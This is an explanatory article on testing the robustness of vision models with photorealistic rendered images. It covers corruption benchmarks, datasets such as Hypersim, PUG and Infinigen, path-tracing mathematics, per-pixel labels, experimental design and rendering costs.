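# Photorealistic Rendered Images for Testing the Robustness of Vision Models, and What They Cost

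## Why test a vision model on rendered images?

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a description of what the image shows. Researchers test these models on images for which they already know the right answer, and the choice of images limits what researchers can learn from a test. Most tests use photographs, but some use rendered images. To make one, a researcher builds or buys a 3D scene, and software calculates the picture a camera would take of it.

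A photographer takes two pictures of a kitchen from the same spot, with a kettle on the near counter and a window in the far wall. In one picture, everything is sharp. In the other, the lens is focused on the window, and the kettle is a grey blur.

### What a vision model outputs

Given the sharp picture, an image classifier outputs a single class, such as "kettle". A segmentation model outputs a class for every pixel, such as "counter" or "window". A depth estimator outputs a depth map, an image that stores each pixel's distance from the camera. Other models output surface normals, which give the direction the surface faces at each pixel, such as towards the ceiling for the counter top. The same network can be used for several of these tasks. *DINOv3* (2025) freezes the general-purpose vision model of the same name and trains only a linear layer on top of it, once for segmentation and once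 for depth.

The correct label for an image or a pixel is called the ground truth, and every score compares a prediction with it. For a classifier, the usual score is accuracy, the share of right answers. For segmentation, it is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the number in at least one of them. For depth and surface normals, it is an average error, often the L1 error, which is the mean absolute difference between prediction and ground truth. A test of depth or normals therefore needs a correct value at every pixel, which is much harder to obtain than a single label for the whole image.

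### What a standard score leaves out

The best-known test set for classifiers is part of ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Such collections draw heavily on photo-sharing sites, and Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that people upload the pictures they want others to see. As a result, unusual backgrounds, angles and lighting are rare. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large library of 3D objects, notes that hardly anyone photographs a television from the floor behind it.

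A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. Robustness is how well the model maintains its performance under such a shift. A high ImageNet score is weak evidence of robustness, because the test photographs tend to show objects the same way the training photographs do. If almost every kettle in both sets is sharp, upright and on a stove, the score is almost no evidence of whether the model would recognize a blurred kettle lying on a bed.

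To measure how much this matters, Barbu and colleagues collected 50,000 new photographs of household objects in odd positions and places. They tested six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 object classes shared with ImageNet, and performance fell by 40–45% from its ImageNet level. ResNet-152, a widely used network, named the object correctly in 29% of the pictures, while people reached about 95% in a preliminary test with seven annotators. Accuracy differed by about 15% between the best and worst backgrounds, 20% between rotations and 15% between viewpoints. When the researchers kept only the favourable conditions, accuracy returned most of the way to its ImageNet level, so the conditions explain the drop better than any general difficulty of the photographs.

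Those models are old, and the gap has narrowed since. *DINOv3* reports that a network with 22 billion parameters scores 89.5% on ImageNet and 74.3% on ObjectNet. That drop of about 15 points is still large for a change of pose and room, though some newer models do better on ObjectNet.

### Photographs taken under the wanted conditions

The direct way to test a vision model under a given condition is to photograph objects in that condition. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues hired people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects in their own homes. Software randomly picked a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. It drew a box over the phone's camera view to show the worker how to pose the object.

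These images are photographs, so they are as realistic as possible, but collecting them takes considerable labour. The project collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and discarded about 48% of them, many because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. At roughly a minute and a half per object and ten dollars an hour, wages come to about 25 cents a photograph, or nearly 50 cents for each one kept, not including the cost of checking the images by hand.

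The photographs are less controlled than the design suggests. Workers matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and nobody controlled the lighting or clutter. Each photograph has labels for its class, room, viewpoint and rotation, but no depth map or surface normals. The set also cannot supply the out-of-focus kitchen, because the software asked workers to confirm that each picture was not too blurry.

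Real photographs can be tightly controlled when the scene is small. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (2015) describes toy vehicles and other miniatures photographed on a turntable, with 8 rotations, 11 cameras, 5 lighting conditions and 3 focus settings. That makes 1,320 photographs of each toy on each background, and the backgrounds were printed satellite maps. The rig can capture the same object in and out of focus with nothing else changed, but it is too small for a scene the size of a kitchen.

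### Photographs altered by a filter

A much cheaper method is to use software to degrade photographs that already have labels. A corruption is a change to an image, such as blur, fog or noise, that leaves the correct answer the same or computable. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced 15 corruptions and applied them to ImageNet's validation photographs. Each has five severity levels, ranging from barely visible to ruinous. The corruptions are called 2D Common Corruptions (2DCC), and the resulting test set is called ImageNet-C.

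Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions a model is likely to meet:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ a photograph from the ordinary distribution $D$, $y$ its true class, and $c$ a corruption from the set $C$. This differs from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change that an attacker could find. Since some corruptions are harder than others, the two researchers divide a model's error rates by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

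$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\,f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\,\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The results for defocus blur are directly relevant to the kitchen. On clean photographs, the later network ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, or about 55% as many mistakes. Under defocus blur, it made 75% as many mistakes as AlexNet, so its relative advantage was much smaller.

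Filters can produce what ObjectNet lacks, an exact pair of images such as the same kitchen sharp and blurred, and the second image needs no new label. But the change is not realistic. A flat filter blurs the kettle and the window by the same amount, whereas a lens blurs each according to its distance from the plane of focus. A flat fog filter has the same flaw, because real fog thickens with distance. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) argues that many filtered images are therefore unlikely to occur in the real world. It offers replacements (3DCC), most of which use the depth or 3D shape of the scene.

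A newer objection is that models may have already seen similar corruptions in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, but training on enormous web collections breaks that condition unintentionally. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large set of images scraped from the web, and easily found pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur and weather. For a model trained on such images, blur is hardly a distribution shift, and a high score may reflect familiarity. The researchers therefore invented six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of small pictures and bent vertical lines. Even on these, the best models matched or beat the best human observers in the study.

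This objection also applies to rendered images, because a realistic blur is also familiar. But rendering can give a closer estimate than an artificial mosaic can of how a model will behave in an actual kitchen with a badly focused camera.

### Images rendered from a 3D scene

In a rendered kitchen, a researcher can move the focus from the window to the kettle without changing any other setting. If the model then fails, the change in focus is the cause. *PUG* (2023), which presents several sets of images made with the Unreal video game engine, gives a similar example. If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but misses the identical elephant in a museum, the background is the cause. Its developers rendered 215,040 images, one for every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations. Each property that they could set independently is called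 a factor of variation, and the software records its value as a label.

This kind of control has often made images less realistic. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) uses 3D models with no background, so that only the rotation can explain a difference between two results. *Objaverse* places its objects on a plain field of ImageNet's average colour, and reports that accuracy drops sharply for unusual orientations. Both designs isolate a cause, but they show a kettle, for example, floating in empty space. A model that uses the stove and the counter as clues may behave differently when they are present. Putting the kettle in a complete, believable kitchen removes that doubt but requires far more modelling.

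### Labels that nobody can draw by hand

The case for rendering is strongest where the ground truth is a value at every pixel. Segmentation labels, for example, are slow to make by hand. *Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016) cites 60 to 90 minutes of work per image for two well-known sets of street photographs. Richter and colleagues labelled 25,000 images from the game Grand Theft Auto V in 49 hours, about seven seconds each, by intercepting the data the game sent to the graphics hardware.

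People cannot label depth or surface normals by hand, however patient they are. They can trace the outline of the kettle but cannot write down the distance to each point on it. Depth cameras and laser scanners can measure those distances in a clear room, but if fog or steam fills the kitchen, it scatters the scanner's light and makes the readings unreliable in exactly the condition under test. The team could scan the room first and photograph it in fog afterwards, provided that nothing moves in between and the camera returns to precisely the same position. Surface normals are even more sensitive to error because they depend on small differences between neighbouring depths, so a slight error in distance can greatly change the calculated angle of a surface.

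A renderer has the scene's geometry before it computes the image, so the depth of each object is available even when the image is foggy or out of focus. In *Hypersim*, Roberts, Ramapuram and colleagues (2020) call per-pixel labels "difficult or impossible" to obtain from real images for many tasks, so they rendered 77,400 images of 461 indoor scenes, with depth, surface normals and object labels for each.

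### What photorealism means

Photorealistic rendering means computing an image from a 3D scene so that it looks like a photograph of that scene. The word "photorealistic" covers three properties, and an image can have one without the others.

Realistic light transport means that light travels and reflects as it does in a real room. For example, daylight comes through a kitchen window, bounces off the tiles and faintly colours the underside of the cupboards. It also depends on the materials, since steel and painted wood reflect light differently.

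Realistic content depends on what is in the scene and how it is arranged. Richter and colleagues stress that commercial games look real partly because of their layouts, moving traffic and many small objects. Beautiful lighting does not guarantee realistic content. Roberts and colleagues bought scenes by professional artists and found many of them staged, with convincing clutter in some parts and unnatural emptiness in others.

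A real camera has a limited depth of field, the range of distances that its lens shows sharply, and it adds distortion and sensor noise. A renderer that treats the camera as a perfect pinhole shows a whole kitchen in sharp focus, however realistic the lighting. Rendering parts of it out of focus requires a lens model. Camera effects can also misalign the image and its labels. Grand Theft Auto V slightly distorts its finished image to imitate a lens, and Richter and colleagues left out that step so that each label stayed on its pixel.

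Which part matters most depends on the test. Studying focus requires a realistic lens, even if the kitchen is rather bare. A simple camera is enough for studying odd backgrounds, as long as the rooms are believable.

### Why researchers use the best images sparingly

More realistic images take more computing time, more work by artists, or both. Roberts and colleagues say they gave up rendering speed for photorealism, which they could do because they were making a fixed set of images and didn't need an interactive world. A corruption test multiplies the work because it needs a new version of every scene for each corruption at each severity level.

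Kar and colleagues made nearly all of their main test set, about a million images, with quick methods that add the corruption to an existing picture. To check whether their focus blur was believable, they would ideally have used real out-of-focus photographs with exact surface normals, but such data are expensive and scarce. Instead, they made 200 comparison images in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program whose photorealistic results often depend on costly manual work. Reference images like these are few in number, and they are more expensive and more realistic than the corruption they are used to check. The comparison is only as good as the reference images, because their blur is also computed rather than produced by a real lens.

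## How does a renderer produce an image with exact labels?

A rendered picture and its labels come from the same 3D scene. The renderer computes the colours from the scene's geometry, materials, lights and camera, and can also output the geometry behind each pixel. People still have to build the scene, name its objects and decide the correct label for a pane of glass or a blurred edge.

### Building the scene

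A renderer usually represents an object's shape as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. A team can buy meshes, make them by scanning real objects, model them by hand or write a program that generates them. For *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection* (2019), Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues combined several of these methods to make training images for an object detector. An artist modeled two real rooms, using laser scans and photographs as a guide. The team bought three more scenes online and added clutter to make them look lived in. A sixth scene contains a warehouse shelf.

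To give the objects believable positions, Hodaň and colleagues then dropped them in a physics simulation from 5 to 50 cm above a table, chair or shelf, so that they came to rest against each other as real objects would. The researchers pointed each camera at a randomly chosen object. Before rendering the slower colour image, they rendered a quick mask of that object and kept the view only if at least 30% of the object was visible.

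Each surface also needs a material, which sets its colour and how it reflects light. Hodaň and colleagues set these properties by hand, making cardboard boxes plain matt and choosing shininess and roughness values for the other objects. They used a model of the sky for outdoor light and ordinary lamps for indoor light.

A weakness in any of these steps shows in the image. In *Procedural Modeling and Physically Based Rendering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Tsirikoglou, Kronander and colleagues (2017) describe realism as a product of five factors: scene composition, geometry, lighting, materials and camera optics. Physically accurate lighting does not make up for a crude mesh. They held their own street scenes to this standard and avoided calling them "photo-realistic".

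### The rendering equation

To colour a pixel, a renderer works out how much light travels towards the camera from the surface behind that pixel. The surface may emit light, as a lamp does, and it reflects light that arrives from elsewhere. The reflected part is a sum over all the directions from which light arrives, weighted by how strongly the material sends that light on towards the camera. Kajiya (1986), in *The Rendering Equation*, wrote this as an integral equation that generalises a variety of earlier rendering methods. In its usual modern form it reads:

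$$L_o(x,\omega_o) = L_e(x,\omega_o) + \int_{\Omega} \rho(x,\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(x,\omega_i)\,(n\cdot\omega_i)\,d\omega_i$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is a point on a surface, and $\omega_o$ is the direction from that point towards the camera.
- $L_o$ is the light leaving the point in that direction. The technical term is radiance, which corresponds to how bright the point looks.
- $L_e$ is the light that the point emits. It is zero for everything except lamps, screens, flames and the like.
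- $\Omega$ is the hemisphere of directions above the surface, $\omega_i$ is one of those directions, and $d\omega_i$ is a tiny patch of directions around it.
- $L_i$ is the light arriving from direction $\omega_i$.
- $\rho$ describes the material. It gives how strongly the surface reflects light from $\omega_i$ into $\omega_o$, and its full name is the bidirectional reflectance distribution function.
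- $n$ is the surface normal, and $n\cdot\omega_i$ is the cosine of the angle between it and the incoming light. Light that arrives at a shallow angle spreads over more of the surface, so it counts for less.

A matt kitchen counter might reflect 60% of the light falling on it, equally in all directions, so its $\rho$ is $0.6/\pi$. If the room were equally bright in every direction, the integral would reduce to the room's brightness times the integral of the cosine over the hemisphere, which is $\pi$, and the counter would look 60% as bright as the room. In a real kitchen the window is far brighter than the cupboards, so the integral has no such simple answer.

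There is a further difficulty, because the light arriving at the counter is the light leaving some other surface. If $y$ is the first surface point in direction $\omega_i$, then

$$L_i(x,\omega_i) = L_o(y,-\omega_i)$$

so the unknown quantity stands on both sides of the equation. The brightness of the counter depends on the tiles, and the brightness of the tiles depends on the counter. As Tsirikoglou and colleagues point out, exact solutions exist only for trivial scenes. The equation also assumes clear air between surfaces. For fog or steam, a renderer needs an extended version that includes the light absorbed and scattered on the way.

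### Path tracing and rasterisation

Path tracing estimates the integral by random sampling. The renderer sends a ray from the camera through a pixel and finds the first surface it meets, say the kettle. It checks whether anything blocks a lamp's light from reaching that point and, if not, adds the lamp's contribution. It then picks a random direction, follows it to the next surface, perhaps the tiles, and repeats these steps until the path ends. One path gives a very rough estimate of the pixel's colour, so the renderer averages many. The number of paths is called the samples per pixel, and too few leave visible grain.

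With $N$ random directions $\omega_k$ at a surface point, drawn with probability density $q(\omega_k)$, the estimate of the reflected light is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\rho(x,\omega_k,\omega_o)\,L_i(x,\omega_k)\,(n\cdot\omega_k)}{q(\omega_k)}$$

The renderer can send more rays towards the bright window than towards a dark corner without making the kitchen too bright, because dividing by $q$ gives less weight to directions it is more likely to sample.

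The same random sampling can imitate a camera. *Further Reading*, a historical note in an online textbook on rendering, traces this idea to Cook, who used it in the 1980s for soft shadows, glossy reflections, motion blur and depth of field. To blur the kettle, the renderer starts its rays at different points on the lens and aims them to meet at the distance in focus. Rays that meet at the far window all return the colour of one spot. Rays that hit the nearer kettle on the way strike it at different places, so the kettle's colours mix.

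Rasterisation works in the opposite order. The software projects each triangle onto the screen and keeps the nearest one at every pixel. A small program called a shader then computes the pixel's colour from the material and the lights. This is fast, but the basic method doesn't trace light between surfaces, so shadows and reflections need separate techniques.

| Effect | Path tracing | Typical rasterisation |
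|---|---|---|
| Soft shadows | Rays to random points on the lamp | A stored view from the lamp, softened by a filter |
| Reflections | Further bounces of the path | Stored pictures of the surroundings, or parts of the current image |
| Light bouncing between matt surfaces | Further bounces of the path | Lighting computed in advance, or a rough estimate |
| Fog | Random scattering and absorption along the ray | A fog colour mixed in by distance, or scattering on a coarse grid |
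| Lens blur | Rays through different points of the lens | A filter on the finished image, guided by depth |

Approximating lens blur can lose part of the scene. A wide lens collects light from slightly around the edge of a nearby kettle, so the blurred rim contains some of the wall behind it. A rasterised image stores only the nearest surface at each pixel, so a blur filter has to estimate what the hidden wall looks like. According to Hodaň and colleagues, shader approximations cause artefacts that are difficult to eliminate.

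The name of a rendering method is not enough to tell how realistic a particular effect is. Tsirikoglou and colleagues path-traced their street scenes but added lens effects afterwards by filtering the image. Game engines also now simulate light more fully than they used to. *PUG* lists Lumen, the Unreal Engine's system for indirect light, among the techniques that could make its environments more realistic. A researcher who wants to test focus or fog therefore needs to know how the renderer computed that effect.

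### Label layers

To colour a pixel, the renderer must determine which surface is visible there. It therefore has the object's identity, the position of the visible point and the direction the surface faces at that point. It can write these values to separate files as label layers, which are images with the same width and height as the colour picture. One such layer is the depth map, which has no sensor error.

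Roberts and colleagues store more than depth, surface normals and object labels for Hypersim. Three further layers separate the colour of a surface from the light falling on it. If $R$ is the matt colour of the material, $I$ the light that reaches it and $S$ the remaining gloss and highlights, the colour image is

$$C = R \times I + S$$

at every pixel. A photograph contains only $C$. With the other layers, researchers can test whether a model mistakes a shadow on the counter for a dark patch of paint.

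Labels need a clear definition even when their values are exact. In Hypersim, depth is the straight-line distance from the surface to the optical centre of the camera. Many other datasets use the distance measured along the viewing axis. For a flat wall 4 m in front of a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, the distance along the viewing axis is 4 m everywhere, while the straight-line distance increases from 4 m in the middle to about 4.6 m at the left and right edges. A test that mixed the two definitions would wrongly count this difference as model error.

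Corruptions cause a more serious problem because they can make the labels wrong. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (Raistrick, Lipson and colleagues, 2023) describes Infinigen, a generator of natural scenes that uses the free 3D program Blender. Blender can output label layers itself, but they are often wrong where the picture contains translucent surfaces, fog, motion blur, focus blur or sampling noise, which are the conditions a robustness test needs.

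Averaging can cause such an error. Suppose half the rays for a pixel on the kettle's blurred rim hit the kettle at 1 m and half hit the wall at 5 m. The average colour is correct, since a real lens also mixes the two, but the average depth is 3 m, where there is no surface.

Raistrick and colleagues avoid this by reading depth, normals and object boundaries from the mesh with separate code. The colour image can then contain fog while the depth layer gives the distance to the rock behind it. Users can leave water or clouds out of the labels even when they appear in the image. For a lake, someone has to choose whether to measure depth to the surface or the bottom, depending on what the test is for.

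Surface normals also require a choice. A lawn has thousands of blades pointing in different directions, so sampling one blade per pixel gives an erratic pattern. Infinigen instead fits a small plane to the depth values around each pixel and uses that plane's normal as the label. The user sets the plane's size, so the label for a rough surface depends partly on how much detail the user wants.

A label can also match the mesh exactly but be wrong for the image. Game artists often use bump mapping, which shades a flat surface as if it had dents and ridges. A brick wall looks rough, but its depth map may be flat. Raistrick and colleagues excluded this technique and gave surfaces real geometric detail, so that ridges visible in the image also appear in the labels.

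### Names for the objects

The renderer can identify which pixels belong to the same mesh, but the mesh may not be labeled as, for example, a kettle. It may also be only part of an object. Artists often build a table from separate legs and a top, and they name the parts for their own convenience or not at all. A person therefore has to group the parts into objects and give each object a class name.

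Roberts and colleagues built a painting tool for labeling objects. To label a table, for example, the user draws a rough rectangle over it, and filters limit the selection to parts not yet assigned to an object, so the walls and floor stay untouched. One click then gives the table its class from a standard list of 40. During rendering, the system saves information that links each pixel to the mesh, so one label applies to every image in which the table appears. The researchers could therefore label and render at the same time, and later change the list of classes without rendering again.

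Some pixels still lack labels. In Hypersim, 88.3% of pixels have a class label and 52.0% have a number identifying the individual object. Every pixel that shows a surface has a depth value, but a segmentation test has to leave out the unlabeled pixels. Hypersim's class coverage is lower than the 98.3% in the game images of Richter and colleagues and higher than the 76% in ScanNet, a dataset of scanned rooms.

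### Hypersim

Hypersim's scenes come from a commercial collection of 568 interiors. Roberts and colleagues removed 107, including scenes with visible rendering faults or geometry they could not export, which left 461. Each scene came with a few camera positions that the artist had chosen to show the room at its best.

Random cameras would often have faced the empty parts of these staged rooms. The researchers also had no object labels yet, so they could not simply ask for views with many chairs and lamps. They noticed that artists use many small triangles for furniture and few large ones for walls, and defined the saliency of a camera position $\mathbf{c}$ as

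$$v(\mathbf{c}) = t^{\alpha}p^{\beta}$$

$t$ is the number of different triangles in view, and $p$ is the fraction of pixels that show some geometry. The positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each matters. If both were 1, a view of 200,000 triangles that fills the frame would score 200,000, while a view of 300,000 triangles that leaves half the pixels empty would score 150,000.

From each camera position set by an artist, the software estimated the free space and sent the camera on a random walk through it, favoring upright views and high saliency. The team discarded 10 of the 784 walks, several of which could drift out through a window, and kept 100 camera positions from each of the remaining 774, which gives the 77,400 images. The team then rendered them on rented cloud computers with V-Ray, a commercial renderer.

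The images contain 49.9 objects on average, compared with 23.5 in NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, so the method finds furnished views. But it measures how finely objects are modelled, not how important they are, so it can choose a view of an ornate lamp over one of a plain refrigerator. A test on these views will also over-represent crowded scenes.

Roberts and colleagues intended Hypersim mainly for training, and its released images are fixed. Someone who wants the same rooms in fog has to obtain the scenes and render them again, which is possible because the researchers published their code and the list of scenes.

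### PUG

PUG's developers wanted to be able to change a scene with a few lines of Python, the language most machine-learning researchers use. They bought or downloaded 3D objects and backgrounds, imported them into the Unreal Engine, and wrote logic there for swapping and moving them. They then compiled everything into a stand-alone Linux program.

A researcher writes a text file that lists settings, such as "elephant", "museum", a size and a camera angle. A Python library sends these over a network connection to the running program, which changes the scene, freezes it and returns an image. The program can in principle supply new images while a neural network is training, although the developers released fixed sets of images.

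The labels are much simpler than Hypersim's. A table gives the settings for every image, including the object's class, but there are no segmentation masks, so the labels can be used to test a classifier but not a depth estimator. The developers chose objects by hand and matched 724 of them to 151 ImageNet classes. Many came from Sketchfab, a website for sharing 3D models, and their quality varies considerably. Hodaň and colleagues used a visibility check to remove pictures in which something blocks the view, but these developers did not remove such pictures, so a model may give a wrong answer only because the object was hidden.

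PUG's ImageNet set has no setting for weather or focus. Adding one requires the Unreal project as well as the images. Gutbier's bachelor thesis, *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin* (2025), reports that the public Python code was incomplete and the Unreal logic was missing. He wrote a plugin that runs inside the engine and varies background, material, light colour, camera position, fog and object.

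### Infinigen

Infinigen generates all its objects instead of using ready-made ones. Each of its 182 generators is a program that produces one kind of thing, such as a fish or a mountain, from random parameters. The programmer knows what each generator makes, so a fish generator can label every fish it produces. Information attached to each object lets users group the masks later, so that all grass has one label or each tree has its own. People still have to write the generators, but they no longer paint the labels by hand.

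Infinigen first creates a coarse landscape and scatters placeholders for objects over it. Simple rules control where things go, such as cacti often growing in deserts and trees thinning out on mountains. It then positions a camera at roughly the height of a person or animal, not too close to any object. From ten candidate views, it picks the one with the greatest variation in depth, which tends to exclude blank hillsides. It generates the detailed objects only after choosing the view, then passes the scene to Cycles, Blender's path tracer.

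Infinigen builds meshes whose triangles are each smaller than a pixel when seen from the chosen camera position. If a researcher moves the camera, the software has to rebuild the meshes at a different level of detail. Raistrick and colleagues found no visible difference in the images, but the meshes differ slightly, which matters for a test that compares surface normals very finely.

The content is less realistic than the light transport. For example, the rules do not make plants avoid shade or prey keep away from predators. The 2023 version covers only nature, so it can test a depth estimator for a drone in a forest but not one for a robot in a kitchen. Its main purpose, like Hypersim's, is to produce training data. Users can set any parameter from Python, so they can also keep a landscape fixed while varying the weather.

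### One change at a time or every combination

To test robustness with any of these scenes, a researcher renders a baseline image, changes one setting and renders the scene again. If only the focus changes, the kettle and the camera stay where they are, so the original depth map remains correct. If the camera moves, the renderer computes new labels for the new position. For training data, Tsirikoglou and colleagues generated an entirely new street for every image, because variety helps a model learn, but a researcher can't isolate the effect of a single change by comparing results from two different streets.

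Most tests involve several factors of variation, and the number of images depends on how the researcher combines them. PUG's animal set, with one image for every combination of animal, background, size, texture and camera angle, is a full grid:

$$70 \times 64 \times 3 \times 4 \times 4 = 215{,}040$$

If the developers had changed one factor at a time from a single baseline image of each animal, they would have needed 72 images per animal (the baseline plus 63 backgrounds, 2 sizes, 3 textures and 3 angles), or 5,040 in total.

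PUG's ImageNet set uses the smaller design. The published values give 122 images for each of the 724 objects, or 88,328 in total. The 122 images cover 64 backgrounds, 18 object rotations, 18 camera rotations, 6 sizes, 9 textures and 7 lights. A full grid of the same values, with the three axes of each rotation varying separately, would need more than a billion images per object.

The saving has a price, because changing one factor at a time cannot detect an interaction, a case in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a classifier recognises a sharp kettle on a stove 90% of the time. On a bed the figure is 80%, and on the stove but out of focus it is 75%. These are invented numbers. If the two losses simply add up, accuracy for a blurred kettle on a bed should be 65%. A one-factor test never renders that picture. A full grid does, and might find 40%. With $a$ for accuracy,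 the interaction is

$$a_{\text{blur, bed}} - a_{\text{blur, stove}} - a_{\text{sharp, bed}} + a_{\text{sharp, stove}} = 40 - 75 - 80 + 90 = -25$$

percentage points. One plausible reason is that the model can recognise a blurred kettle from the stove around it, or a sharp kettle without the stove, but fails when it has neither clue. In use, a model often meets such combinations, since a dark room also makes focusing harder.

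The smaller design also limits each result to the baseline setting in which it was measured. *PUG* varies rotation, size and texture only against an empty salt flat, and varies the lights only in an opera house. A model's sensitivity to rotation may differ in a cluttered kitchen, and the data don't measure the difference. *PUG* also calls the lighting factor light intensity, which is misleading because the seven listed values are colours such as red, blue and white.

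A full grid also gives a more reliable average for each factor. Every background in the animal set appears in 3,360 images, across all sizes, textures and angles, whereas the 5,040-image version would have only 70 per background. Those 3,360 images still show only 70 animal models, so researchers learn little from the extra images about elephants that look different from the one in the set. A grid also lets researchers train a vision model on some combinations and test it on others, for example by training on images in which only certain animals appear on every background.

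Rendering every combination of factors is practical when each factor has few values. Gutbier rendered 86,016 images by combining 28 object models from seven classes with 8 backgrounds, 6 materials, 4 light colours, 8 camera positions and fog on or off. Testers can use such a set to measure whether fog hurts a model's performance more in a crowded scene than in a plain one, which separate tests of fog and background would not reveal.

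Neither design guarantees that each setting changes only one physical factor. PUG's 64 backgrounds include a Tokyo street by day and a Tokyo street by night. Moving an elephant between them changes both the scene behind the elephant and the light on it. *PUG* treats a failure after such a change as proof that the background is responsible. That holds if "background" means the whole environment, including its lamps and anything that blocks the view. To separate the effect of the scenery from that of the lighting, a researcher would have to render the pair again with the same light on the elephant.

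## What does photorealistic rendering cost?

A rendered image can cost from about a tenth of a cent to more than half a dollar, depending on the renderer, the scene and how much grain the researcher will accept. Roberts and colleagues spent $57,000 on Hypersim, including $6,000 on the 461 scenes and $51,000 on rendering the 77,400 images. They estimated that the total was 56% of the cost of training Megatron-LM, an open-source language model of the time.

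### Hypersim's accounts

The average image, at 1024 × 768 pixels, cost 67 cents and took 26 vCPU-hours to render. A vCPU-hour is one hour of work by one virtual processor rented from a cloud provider. The full set took 231 vCPU-years, or 2.4 years on a single machine with about 96 virtual processors. Renting a hundred such machines would cut the wait to about nine days without changing the bill much, because cloud providers charge for total machine time.

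Since 231 years is about 2.02 million hours, the team paid roughly 2.5 cents per vCPU-hour.

The 57,000 dollars do not include labour. Labelling the objects took 369 hours, an average of 48 minutes per scene. At an assumed wage of 20 dollars an hour, that would add about 7,400 dollars, more than the price of the scenes. Filtering scenes and camera paths by hand took less than eight hours. The total also omits the salaries of the researchers who wrote the camera software, the cloud rendering system and the labelling tool, which may well have been the largest expense.

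The labelling time works out to about 17 seconds per image, compared with seven seconds for the Grand Theft Auto V images. But another thousand images of the same kitchen would need no further labelling.

### Why the average is a poor guide to a small budget

Roberts and colleagues report that the cost per image is lognormally distributed, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most images cost less than the average, and a few cost far more. A likely reason is that rendering time is roughly the product of several factors, such as the number of light paths, the number of bounces per path and the work per bounce. If a room full of glass doubles two of these factors, the cost quadruples.

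For a lognormal cost, the mean is higher than the median by a factor that depends only on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the logarithm:

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, a value chosen only for illustration. With a mean of 67 cents, half of the images would cost less than 41 cents, and one in twenty would cost more than 2.10 dollars. The most expensive tenth of the images would account for 39% of the total cost.

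This makes it risky to plan a budget from a small trial, which will probably miss the expensive images and underestimate the total. Images of the same room also tend to have similar costs, because they share lamps and materials, so rendering more views of one kitchen does little to improve the estimate. In the extreme case where all images of a scene cost the same, and with $\sigma$ still at 1, the average over 10 random scenes would typically be off by about 41%, and the average over 461 scenes by about 6%.

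Roberts and colleagues published the cost of every image, partly so that others could weigh it against the image's usefulness. A researcher can keep costs down by dropping the expensive images or limiting the rendering time for each image. But if glass and dark corners make an image expensive, dropping such images removes difficult cases from the test, and a time limit leaves those images with the most grain.

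### How the figure would change today

Hypersim's prices date from about 2020. If someone rendered the same set again on the same kind of processor, each additional cent per vCPU-hour would add 26 cents to the cost of an average image and about 20,000 dollars to the total. Moving the work to graphics processors (GPUs), which can follow many light paths at once, would change the cost more.

*SimpleProc* (2026), which generates training scenes for estimating depth from several photographs, reports that rendering takes 262 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. *Action-guided generation of 3D functionality segmentation data* (2025) lists the rental price of an A100, a data-centre GPU, as about 4.10 dollars an hour. Combining the two figures gives about 30 cents per image, or 23,000 dollars for as many images as Hypersim contains.

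This estimate is rough because the price and the rendering time belong to different cards, and *SimpleProc*'s scenes are not furnished rooms designed by professional artists. It is safer to calculate the break-even time. At 4.10 dollars an hour, a GPU has to finish an image in less than about ten minutes to cost less than Hypersim's 67 cents. The times below suggest that many scenes would easily meet that limit, but a fair comparison would require rendering Hypersim's own scenes on a GPU at the same quality.

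### Why path tracing is slow

The grain in a path-traced image shrinks slowly as the renderer averages more light paths. If the brightness returned by one path has standard deviation $v$, the sum of $N$ independent paths has variance $Nv^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides the variance by $N^2$, which leaves $v^2/N$. The typical error of the average is therefore

$$\text{error} = \frac{v}{\sqrt{N}}$$

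Halving the grain requires four times as many paths, which take about four times as long to trace. Reducing it to a tenth requires a hundred times as many paths.

Published sample counts vary widely. *SceneNet RGB-D* (McCormac, Handa and colleagues, 2016) used 16 samples per pixel for five million images of randomly furnished rooms. *CAD2Render* (Moonen, Vanherle and colleagues, 2022) measured its path tracer at 500. For Infinigen, Raistrick and colleagues used 10,000, which they describe as standard among Blender artists and enough to remove almost all grain.

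In a dark kitchen corner, one path in ten might reach the window and return a brightness of 1, while the other nine return 0. The true brightness is then 0.1, and $v$ is 0.3. With 16 samples, the typical error is 0.075, or 75% of the true value. It falls to about 13% with 500 samples and to 3% with 10,000. Rendering with 10,000 samples takes 625 times as much work as with 16 and reduces the grain by a factor of 25. The renderer would need 40,000 samples to halve the error again.

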